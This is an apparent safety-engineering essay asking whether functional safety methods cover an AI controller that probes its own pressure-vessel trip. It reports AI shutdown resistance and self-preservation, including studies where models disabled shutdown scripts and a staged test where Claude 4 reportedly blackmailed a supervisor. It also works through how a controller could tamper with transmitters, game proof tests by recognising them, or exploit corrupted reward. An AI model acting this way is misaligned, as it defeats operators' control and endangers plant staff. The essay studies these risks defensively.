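The classes matter when AI is part of the safety function, for instance if a neural network decided when to close the vessel's shutdown valve. They matter little when an AI system runs the vessel but three transmitters and a conventional logic solver protect it. The trip then contains no AI, and IEC 61508 applies to it in full.

TR 5469 includes this arrangement in its scope, which covers "non-AI safety related functions" that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, although according to a later passage the report focuses on AI used within safety functions or to design them. The report also sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety, from level A, where the AI is part of the safety system, to level D, where it has no effect on the safety function. Levels C and D are the relevant ones for the vessel's controller.

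At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report's example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the rate of demands on the safety system. A controller that holds the vessel's pressure would change that rate even if it worked perfectly. At level D, "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" prevent any effect on the safety function. The report's example is a sandbox or a hypervisor, which are software barriers that confine a program to its own part of a computer.

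A controller that searches for weaknesses fits neither level well. Its influence on the trip might go far beyond the number of demands, since it could also change the transmitter readings. An engineer who places it at level D because it runs in a sandbox is assuming that the sandbox will hold. That assumption is reasonable for a program that never tests the barrier, and engineers can check it in the usual way, but a controller that searches for weaknesses might find a way out.

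TR 5469 has a clause on malicious inputs, but the attacks named in its headings are all on the AI model. Another clause covers a supervision function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. A third covers problems that arise when a system learns from its environment, and an engineer would look there first for help with a controller that learns to get around a trip. None of the report's clause headings mentions equipment that acts against its own guard.

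The successor, TS 22440, will keep the arrangement in its scope. Its first part will include requirements for non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The third part will include general considerations on security, which BSI, the British standards body, summarizes as how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. In that summary, the AI system is the target of threats that come from elsewhere.

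## From 2015: AI systems that may interfere with their own shutdown

Since 2015, AI researchers have analysed how an AI system might itself interfere with the means of shutting it down.

A system can interfere with its own shutdown without fearing being switched off. A controller that keeps whatever behaviour yields the most product can prevent trips either by holding the vessel's pressure well below 12 bar or by making the transmitters read low. The plant's operators want only the first, but both raise output, so the controller has no basis for telling them apart.

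A search can find an action like that even if nobody expected it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes how two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The paper's general argument, taken from earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, is that a system can achieve almost any goal more fully if it keeps running, so almost any goal gives it an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

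### Four conditions for a correctable system

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They set four minimum conditions:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
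4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The third condition applies to the vessel's controller, which adjusts the pressure all day and could detect, months before the annual proof test, that one transmitter no longer responds. A corrigible controller would report the fault, but reporting it would not serve the objective of a controller that only maximizes output, because a stuck transmitter makes a trip less likely.

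Soares and colleagues reject the obvious way to meet the conditions, which is to penalize violations, for instance by deducting points for deception. The penalty would give the system a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to run such a search even if it will probably fail. They argue that nobody should fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heater. Functional safety consists largely of such additions. Engineers add a trip to a vessel that could burst, for example, and this works because steel doesn't respond to the presence of a trip. For a system that might respond, Soares and colleagues want a design that creates no incentive to resist.

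### What a shutdown has to be worth

They tried to define such a system mathematically. It receives one score for normal operation and another, c, for shutting down once someone has pressed its shutdown button. On the vessel, the trip plays the part of the button. Suppose a normal day scores 100 and there is a 10 percent chance of a trip. The controller can lower the transmitters' readings, which costs it 1 point of output and rules out the trip:

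Leave the trip alone: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1c = 90 + 0.1c

Lower the readings: 100 − 1 = 99

The controller scores higher by lowering the readings whenever c is below 90. A trip that stops production for most of the day might score 30, so the controller gains by tampering. If c is well above 100, it gains by causing trips. Between these values is a range in which it does neither, but the range narrows as tampering takes fewer points off the score. If tampering took off only 0.01 points, c would have to be at least 99.9. With only one demand a year, the gain per day is much smaller than in this example, but a single change to a transmitter's settings may take almost nothing off the score and last for years.

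One remedy is to set the value of shutdown equal to the value the system expects from continuing to run, and to adjust c whenever that expectation changes. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system would not give up any output to change the chance of a shutdown, and therefore would not give up any to keep the shutdown mechanism working. If it wrote the software for new machinery, it would leave out the shutdown command if including it were even slightly inconvenient. Stopping the original system may then leave the new machinery running. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment, counts a system as shut down only if its subordinate agents have stopped too.

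The remedy also creates a strange incentive for a system to press its own shutdown button. In Soares and colleagues' example, a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches the toss. It can also build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The remedy makes a press worth the same, so building the arm is worth 10 however the coin lands. The paper offers no solution that meets all its requirements.

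### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result. His agent doesn't have to maximize a score, only to behave as if it had beliefs and preferences. It has three options:

- **Leave:** it leaves the shutdown button alone, and it expects a press with probability g.
- **Prevent:** it tries to stop anyone pressing the button, which lowers the probability to f.
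- **Cause:** it tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to h.

The options change only the chance of a press. They don't affect what happens after a press or without one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique, sets out the six conditions that the theorem requires:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Menu independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available |
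| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Monotonicity | It favours a higher chance of the better prospect |
| Indifference to shifts between equals | Moving probability between two prospects it ranks equally makes no difference to it |
| Backward induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and chooses now on that basis |
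| Indifference to attempted manipulation | It cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button |

If an agent meets these conditions and prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed to what it expects when it is, it will reliably choose Prevent. If it has the opposite preference, it will choose Cause. Suppose the chance of a press is 10 percent under Leave, 1 percent under Prevent and 50 percent under Cause. The same two outcomes are possible under all three options, so an agent that prefers to keep running has a 90 percent chance of getting what it prefers under Leave, 99 percent under Prevent and 50 percent under Cause.

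Tampering involves no loss to the agent in this setting, but a further theorem covers cases where it does. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept. Another theorem suggests that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

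None of this shows that a real system meets the six conditions. Thornley uses them as a checklist, because anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button must be sure that it violates at least one. He found no condition for which it was clear both that developers could train a useful agent to violate it and that violating it would help. The theorem also doesn't matter for an agent that can't reach the button. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that can't prevent its own shutdown. Engineers who separate the control system from the trip system are trying to ensure that no controller can prevent a shutdown either.

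Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he doubts that it describes an agent that someone has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once a person has asked. The request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, which should change what the agent expects. But this effect is hard to predict. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI assistant who each have information the other lacks. Giving either of them more information can make the assistant defer to the human more or less, even under idealized assumptions.

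Thorstad's argument also depends on the controller receiving a request, and a trip doesn't involve one. A controller could lower the transmitters' readings weeks before a demand, when nobody has asked it for anything. A controller that gave weight to the obvious wish of the people running the plant for a working trip would leave the readings alone, but a production score gives that wish no weight.

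Thornley and several colleagues have since tried to remove the preference itself. They trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long a run lasts and to do as well as possible whatever its length. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent misses chances to do useful work. In his example, an agent can extend a run from two steps to five and collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent extends it only half the time. The same difficulty would arise on the vessel, where the controller should avoid needless trips but not necessary ones.

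### A corrupted reward channel

Besides the trip, a system that learns by trial and error depends on the channel that carries its reward, a number that scores each situation the system gets into. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when that number is wrong. They mention an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

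Their model starts from the usual description of such a learner, with a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C then determines the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In most states C changes nothing. In the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high one. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible strategy would in the same environment. If the true reward and the corruption could take any form at all, every strategy π satisfies:

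Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

Here M is the set of possible environments, s₀ is the starting state and t is the number of steps. Reg is the regret in the worst of those environments, and the maximum is over all strategies π′. So even the best strategy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

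To get further, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are certainly free of corruption, for instance because the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They still construct an environment, with 2 corrupt states among n risky ones, in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 when n is 100. Even an agent that tries to allow for corruption does this badly, because it observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false reward.

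The result changes if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in a different state, as when a person in the kitchen tells a robot the true reward for standing in the shower. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time, provided it can observe each one either from a state that is certain to give correct observations or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong and all the correct ones agree, so the majority is right.

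For q = 1 this means three observations, the same arithmetic as 2oo3 voting, where two accurate transmitters outvote a false one. An engineer can estimate from failure rates and the beta factor how often wear will disable two transmitters at once, whereas Everitt and colleagues assume q. The agent can't check the assumption, because if every state were corrupt in a consistent way, the observations would be the same as if none were. The assumption is plausible for sensor errors that occur only in certain places, which is the use they have in mind. It fails if somebody who needs two false readings can reach two of the vessel's isolation valves.

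The theorem also helps only an agent designed to seek its true reward. An agent that maximizes observed reward will go to the corrupt state however many other observations contradict it. For such agents, Everitt and colleagues suggest a weaker search, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold instead of choosing the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent's average regret is at most 0.06. This bound also depends on an assumed limit on how many states are corrupt.

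### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

By 2025, researchers could test working language models for this behaviour. In a study that Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. The models fetched each new problem by running a command. Partway through, the researchers told them that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

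An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of shutdown interference to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if doing so interfered with its task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 percent, and giving shutdown priority over any other instruction reduced it to 2 percent.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined why models resisted shutdown. They read the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting and found that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as the main task. The resistance vanished once the prompt clearly stated that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, they also eliminated it in three leading models by explaining that a model could comply if it kept running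 the command that fetched the next problem.

This is good evidence against a general drive for self-preservation in that test, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on a trip. A controller that disables the shutdown valve to finish a batch defeats the trip even without such a drive, and its task instructions may well be ambiguous about whether it may do so.

Thorstad asks a narrower question, whether the evidence shows that AI systems would resist shutdown when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks it doesn't, because the maths problems involved no serious harm, a single study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

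The third objection holds only for the runs with added instructions, since three models resisted at high rates without them. The other objections are sound, but they don't refute the more modest claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones will do so unless developers intervene. Thorstad himself expects little dispute about this claim, and it is the one that matters for the vessel. The size of the remaining rate also matters. Grok 4's 2 percent would fall in the SIL 1 band if it were a probability of failure on demand, but it isn't, because nobody chose the runs to represent the demands that a model would meet in service.

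### Stopping on request

The newest tests give much lower rates. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks. The agent could check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model on any set was 11.7 percent, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on every set.

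In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the refusals came after the agent had checked the request's signature and received confirmation, so doubt about who had sent the request doesn't explain all the refusals. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason. When the model Kimi K3 received an order to stop along with a warning about its computing budget, it took the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

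Without the signature check, the models had the same trade-off as a voting arrangement, between missing genuine requests to stop and acting on false ones. On the set with the highest rates, Qwen ignored 47.5 percent of genuine requests but stopped for none of the 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files and query results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 percent of genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes.

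These rates measure obedience, but a trip is supposed to work whether or not the controller obeys. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. Schlatter's test is closer to the vessel's situation because the models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. According to Thorstad, in an earlier test by Anthropic, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions outside such staged scenarios.

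### Models that recognize tests

A proof test is useful because a frozen transmitter behaves the same way under test as it does at a real demand. A language model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model recognized tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one training run.

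To see how far this could distort a result, suppose an agent resists 5 percent of real shutdowns but never resists when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction r of the tests, the measured rate is:

measured rate = (1 − r) × 5%

At r = 20.6 percent, the tests would show a rate of 4 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. At r = 95 percent, they would show 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the true rate. A tester who knew r could correct for it, but testers may not know r, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

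Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognize by using recordings of developers' real work sessions. They had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the two sets of standard tasks, and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. Transcripts of ordinary use averaged 0.81, so the developers' sessions looked no more like tests to these judges than real use did. But the judges were not the models under test, so their scores don't measure what those models recognized.

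## Why neither failure model covers a system that searches for weaknesses in its trip channels

Suppose the logic solver on the pressure vessel fails to trip on one input in a million, where an input is a complete pattern of pressures, signal timings and settings. If it had no other flaw, its probability of failure on demand would be a tenth of the lower limit of the SIL 4 band, and a test of 46,000 simulated demands would have about a 95% chance of missing the flaw.

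The vessel produces one demand a year. If nothing links the demands to the flaw, the chance that one of them triggers it within ten years is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10 ≈ 0.00001

Now suppose the vessel's controller is a searching system and tries a million inputs at random. The chance that at least one of them triggers the flaw is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

That is about 63,000 times higher. A controller that has found the input can also trigger the flaw every time, whereas after a random demand happens to trigger it, the next demand still has only one chance in a million of doing so.

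At one trial a minute, a million trials take almost two years, but a simulator that runs ten a second finishes them in 28 hours. A thousand copies of the controller that share what they learn need only a thousand trials each.

Random trials are also a slow way to search. Suppose the input has six settings with ten possible values each, or a million combinations. If each correct setting lowers the pressure reading a little, the controller can find the settings one at a time, in at most 60 trials. Systems that learn by trial and error do well when partial progress raises their score.

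The search would be much harder on the real vessel, because every failed attempt at 12 bar trips the plant and no operator would allow a million trips. With one attempt a day for ten years, the controller would have a 0.4 percent chance of finding the flaw. The 63 percent chance therefore applies where failed attempts don't trip the plant, such as in a simulator, on a copy of the software, or in small experiments with the transmitters' settings while the vessel is at 8 bar.

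### From an average to a maximum

Schäbe, in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, makes the same point as Littlewood, that design faults can often have a failure probability because the surroundings trigger them at random. In Littlewood's formula, the surroundings appear as P(d), the probability of each input d. If f(d) is 1 when the trip fails on that input and 0 when it works, the probability of failure on demand is an average:

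p = Σ P(d) × f(d)

A controller that has finished searching doesn't leave the input to chance. It can pick any input from R, the set of inputs that it can bring about, so the relevant figure becomes:

max f(d), over every d in R

For the flaw in the logic solver, p is 0.000001. The maximum is 1 if the controller can produce the triggering input and 0 if it can't, however rarely that input occurs in normal running.

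The failure probability p still matters while the system is searching. If only one input in a billion triggers the flaw, a million random trials have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A low p therefore delays discovery, but how long depends on how fast the system can search.

*The Notion of Security Risk* describes the same change for human attackers, where the chance of harm rises enormously once a way to exploit the flaw exists. Service records from before then are accurate but no longer help predict failures.

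Schäbe goes further and says that the concept of probability fails when a hacker attacks a system. That is a little too strong, because the 63 percent is also a probability. But that figure depends on both the flaw and the search, so an engineer can't calculate it from the logic solver's record alone.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) suggest treating AI as a source of random failures and giving an AI system part of the budget for random dangerous failures that its SIL allows. This requires training data that represent future use, and behaviour that is statistically predictable. Their example is a simple classifier that calls an object "left" if a measured value is below a threshold and "right" if it is above. If the values of "left" objects follow a normal distribution and the threshold is two standard deviations above their mean, the classifier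 gets 2.3 percent of them wrong. But if a "left" object could set its own value, it could land above the threshold every time. The method may well suit an AI system that reads signals from equipment that doesn't respond to it, but a system that searches for weaknesses in its trip channels doesn't meet the method's conditions.

### What happens to differently designed channels

The models of software diversity also average over demands. In the earlier example, 1 percent of pressure rises started with an out-of-range signal, and a fifth of all teams using method A would write software that mishandled it. A controller that can produce such a signal can do so at every demand. The probability that both versions fail is then the largest value of θ² among the inputs in R, instead of the average of θ². With one version from each method, it is the largest value of θA × θB.

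| Software in the trip | Random demand | Demand chosen by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| One version, method A | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Two versions, method A | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| One version each, methods A and B | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Every figure rises a hundredfold because the hard inputs made up one demand in a hundred. The relative benefit of diversity is unchanged, and a second version developed by method A still improves the trip by a factor of five.

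However, the last column describes a controller that knows which kind of input is hard and makes a single attempt. A controller that can try many inputs on the installed versions does better. Suppose the out-of-range signals come in 100 different forms, and a fifth of teams mishandle each form, independently of the other forms. Two versions by method A still fail together on 0.0004 of random demands, but the chance that they share at least one form that defeats both is:

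1 − (1 − 0.2²)^100 ≈ 0.98

Real programs can share enough failures to make such a search practical. Of the program pairs mentioned from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the worst failed together on 325 of a million inputs. A controller trying inputs at random would have an even chance of finding such an input within about 2,100 trials.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a complicated channel A and a possibly perfect channel B changes differently. It multiplies A's failure probability by the probability that B is imperfect. If the controller can make A fail at will, A's failure probability becomes 1, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The probability that B is imperfect stays the same, because a perfect design has no failing input to find. A channel that is only nearly perfect offers much less protection. A flaw that makes B fail on one demand in a million adds at most 0.000001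 to the bound for random demands, but, like the logic solver's flaw, a million random trials have a 63 percent chance of finding it.

### One method for three transmitters

Two-out-of-three voting protects against wear because transmitters wear out largely independently. Suppose the controller discovers a network command that makes one transmitter read low. If the other two are the same model with the same access rights, the command works on them as well. Once it has worked on one transmitter, the chance that it works on a second is close to 1, as it was for the three processors that took their program from one workstation in the Triton attack. Engineers could express this as a beta factor of 1, but the 15 percent from the Norwegian records would be irrelevant because it is based on failures that nobody was trying to cause.

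If the transmitters are of different makes, the controller has to find a second method to defeat them both. How much this helps depends on whether it can keep the first transmitter disabled while it works on the second. Suppose each transmitter has a weakness that the controller has a one-in-a-million chance of finding in each trial. If it can defeat them one after the other, it needs two million trials on average. If it learns nothing until it defeats both in the same trial, it needs a trillion.

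Reliability engineers multiply the failure probabilities of independent channels to get the probability that all of them fail. But a controller that can detect when it has defeated one channel can work on the channels one at a time, so each added channel increases the total search effort only by the effort needed to defeat that channel.

### Volkswagen's test mode

A proof test relies on the assumption that a transmitter behaves the same way when a technician pressurizes it as when the vessel does. Emissions tests rely on a similar assumption, which Volkswagen deliberately violated. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with a defeat device, the legal term for a part or program that weakens emissions controls in normal driving. Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and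 air pressure. A car on a test bench follows a fixed speed schedule while nobody turns the wheel. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy when they drove two Volkswagen models with measuring equipment on board. Both had met the limit on the test bench, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Repeating the bench test would not have revealed this, because the software would have detected the test each time. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

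The case shows that a product can distinguish a test from normal use with ordinary sensors it already has. People designed this software, so the case doesn't show that a controller would learn the same behavior by itself. The vessel's proof test is just as easy to recognize. Once a year, on a day shift, one transmitter goes to 12 bar while the other two stay at 8, a pattern that a real pressure rise never produces.

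A controller that restored the transmitters' settings whenever it detected this pattern would pass every test. It wouldn't need a concept of a test to learn this. If low readings improve its score only while the vessel is producing, it may learn to lower them only then.

In the formula PFDavg = λτ/2, halving the test interval τ halves PFDavg. More frequent testing helps with faults the test can detect, such as a frozen transmitter, but it does nothing about tampering by the controller that the test never catches. The calculated PFDavg would still improve while the tampering continued.

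### When the demand comes while the trip is down

The estimate of one accident in 200 years for the vessel comes from multiplying one demand a year by a PFDavg of 0.005, which means that the trip is out of action for 44 hours a year on average. Suppose the controller disables it for exactly 44 hours each year and lets the pressure pass 12 bar once a year, always within those hours. The demand rate is still one a year and the PFDavg is still 0.005, but the vessel now has an accident every year instead of every 200. Both inputs to the multiplication are correct, and only the multiplication is wrong. With D for a demand at a given moment and F for a trip that is out of action then, the full expression is:

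P(D and F) = P(D) × P(F) + Cov(D, F)

When demands and failures are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the usual formula holds. For this controller, the covariance accounts for nearly all of the result.

A controller can develop this pattern without aiming to damage the vessel. If running at 13 bar increases output, the controller will learn to do so only when the trip is down, because otherwise the trip would stop production.

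Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, raises the same objection to a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage. One of the faults Cox lists is that it does not adjust for correlations between these factors. In the vessel's case, the demand rate corresponds to the probability of an attack, and PFDavg to the probability that the attack succeeds.

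A system can create the correlation just by waiting. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. A more patient attacker sets the threshold higher, strikes less often and succeeds more often. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defences. Similarly, a controller that could detect a stuck shutdown valve could raise the pressure only when the valve was stuck, without tampering with anything.

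### Fewer faults and the one that remains

IEC 61508 responds to systematic failures by requiring a disciplined process, which should leave fewer faults in the trip. When demands are random, having fewer faults proportionally lowers the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a logic solver has 20 separate faults, each triggered by one input in a million. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.00002. If a better process leaves only 2 faults, the probability falls by a factor of ten.

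A searching system needs only one of them. With n flaws, the chance that a million random trials find at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−n):

| Flaws left | Failure probability, random demand | Chance that a million trials find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00002 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.000002 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from removing the last flaw, and engineers rarely know when they have removed it. Ladkin thinks there may be ways to estimate how many undiscovered weaknesses a system contains, as there are for undiscovered bugs. Such an estimate would help a plant's operators decide how worried to be, but it would seldom justify claiming that no weaknesses remain.

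Correcting a wrong transmitter range fixes that failure permanently, but if a controller has learned to lower the readings through the network, closing that route does not change the controller, how it is scored or its search for weaknesses.

Closing routes slows the search. Suppose five such flaws remain and operators correct each one as soon as the controller finds it. The first discovery takes 200,000 trials on average, the second another 250,000, and the fifth another million. The controller finds all five in about 2.3 million trials. This favourable case assumes that someone notices every discovery at once and that no correction introduces a new flaw. If the only sign of a discovery is a trip that fails to act, operators learn about it too late.

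### The dispute over probabilities of attack

Engineers might try to keep their existing methods and add one number, the probability that the controller tampers. Terrorism analysts argued about a similar proposal in the years after 2001.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. It used event trees, which divide a scenario into steps and give each branch a probability. The method came from studies of reactor accidents, and a briefing among the papers later collected by DHS (2008) calls its translation to bioterrorism "in general straightforward". For each decision by the terrorists, such as which agent to use, experts estimated the probability of each choice.

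A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, rejected the assessment in 2008. It found mathematical errors and also objected to how the tree represented terrorists. In its view, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The experts' probabilities rested on past events, whereas a terrorist looks ahead and keeps adjusting tactics to exploit any visible weakness. The committee still considered probability suited to describing uncertainty, but it objected to relying on estimated probabilities alone to represent an adversary's decisions that respond to the defence.

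The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes three alternatives. One has three stages. The defender chooses a set of defences d, the attacker observes them and chooses an attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with measures m:

min over d, max over a, min over m: damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)

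The middle stage takes the maximum, which also replaced the average in the vessel's case. The chapter describes the model as very conservative, since the defender prepares for the worst possible attack, but presents this as good management. Cox recommends a two-stage version in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, also distinguish adversaries, who can observe a defender's weaknesses, from natural and engineering hazards.

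DHS commissioned a defence from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They conceded that the probability of an attack depends on the defences and changes over time, but argued that analysts can estimate it for the current defences and estimate it again whenever the defences change. Experts may be unable to say how likely a radiological attack is, for example, but many would agree that it is more likely than a nuclear one. The two analysts and their co-authors published the argument in a journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). Brown and Cox quote it as claiming "no fundamental difference" between such estimates and those for natural or engineered systems.

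Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven prominent experts. Five agreed that event trees and probabilistic analysis are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using such methods alone but wanted to supplement rather than replace them. The poll shows that the committee's view was not the consensus of the field. It is weak evidence of whether the estimates were good, because the experts judged the approach in general and didn't necessarily know the assessment.

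Brown and Cox argued that attacks differ from natural hazards such as earthquakes because an attacker can respond to the forecast. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the middle one, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two look too hard. The attacks the experts call most likely will then never happen, whatever ranking they produce.

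Another of their examples doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the defender's estimates. Attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either could kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one, which would save 900,000 of them, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever attack comes. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 0.6 chance that it would, and otherwise the attacker switches to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

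Protect against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Protect against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The spread-out defence is now the better one because the attacker can investigate before acting, as a searching system does. None of the original probabilities has changed.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously account for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for what only the attacker knows. They recommend using a range of attack probabilities and choosing the defence that limits the largest expected loss within that range.

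Other work takes a position between these two. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, had already proposed a model in which the likelihood of an attack depends on the defences. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls it philosophically suitable to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. This is a weaker claim than saying that risk is the product of the three, since a function can include their correlations.

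Brown and Cox have the stronger argument about fixed estimates. Re-estimating the probability after each change of defences doesn't help if the attacker learns something new while the defences stay the same. The defenders of probability are right that a plant must still decide how to divide its money, and that planning only for the worst case can waste it. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, because a model that calculates the attacker's choice can still produce a probability.

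The vessel's engineers know more about their adversary than terrorism analysts know about theirs, because they wrote the controller's scoring rules. In the earlier calculation, the controller gained by lowering the readings exactly when a shutdown was worth less than 90 points. The probability of tampering was an output of that calculation, and it could jump from 0 to 1 when someone adjusted the scoring. No record of past tampering would have predicted the jump. But the calculation also required a list of the controller's options and what it would lose by taking each one, and a system that searches for weaknesses may find options that aren't on the list.

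### Tampering as a systematic failure

IEC 61508 classes every failure that isn't a random hardware failure as systematic, so someone could object that the standard already covers tampering. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lends this objection some support by arguing that techniques developed for random hardware failures are unsuitable for AI, because they don't uncover the design problems behind its systematic failures.

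The objection is correct as a reading of the standard. Each act of tampering also uses a weakness with a deterministic effect. A transmitter behind a closed isolation valve gives a wrong pressure reading every time, and a lock on the valve removes that route. The classification also prevents engineers from dismissing tampering as outside the standard. The hazard analysis must consider tampering when it is reasonably foreseeable, and the lifecycle requires someone to specify, check and maintain the defences.

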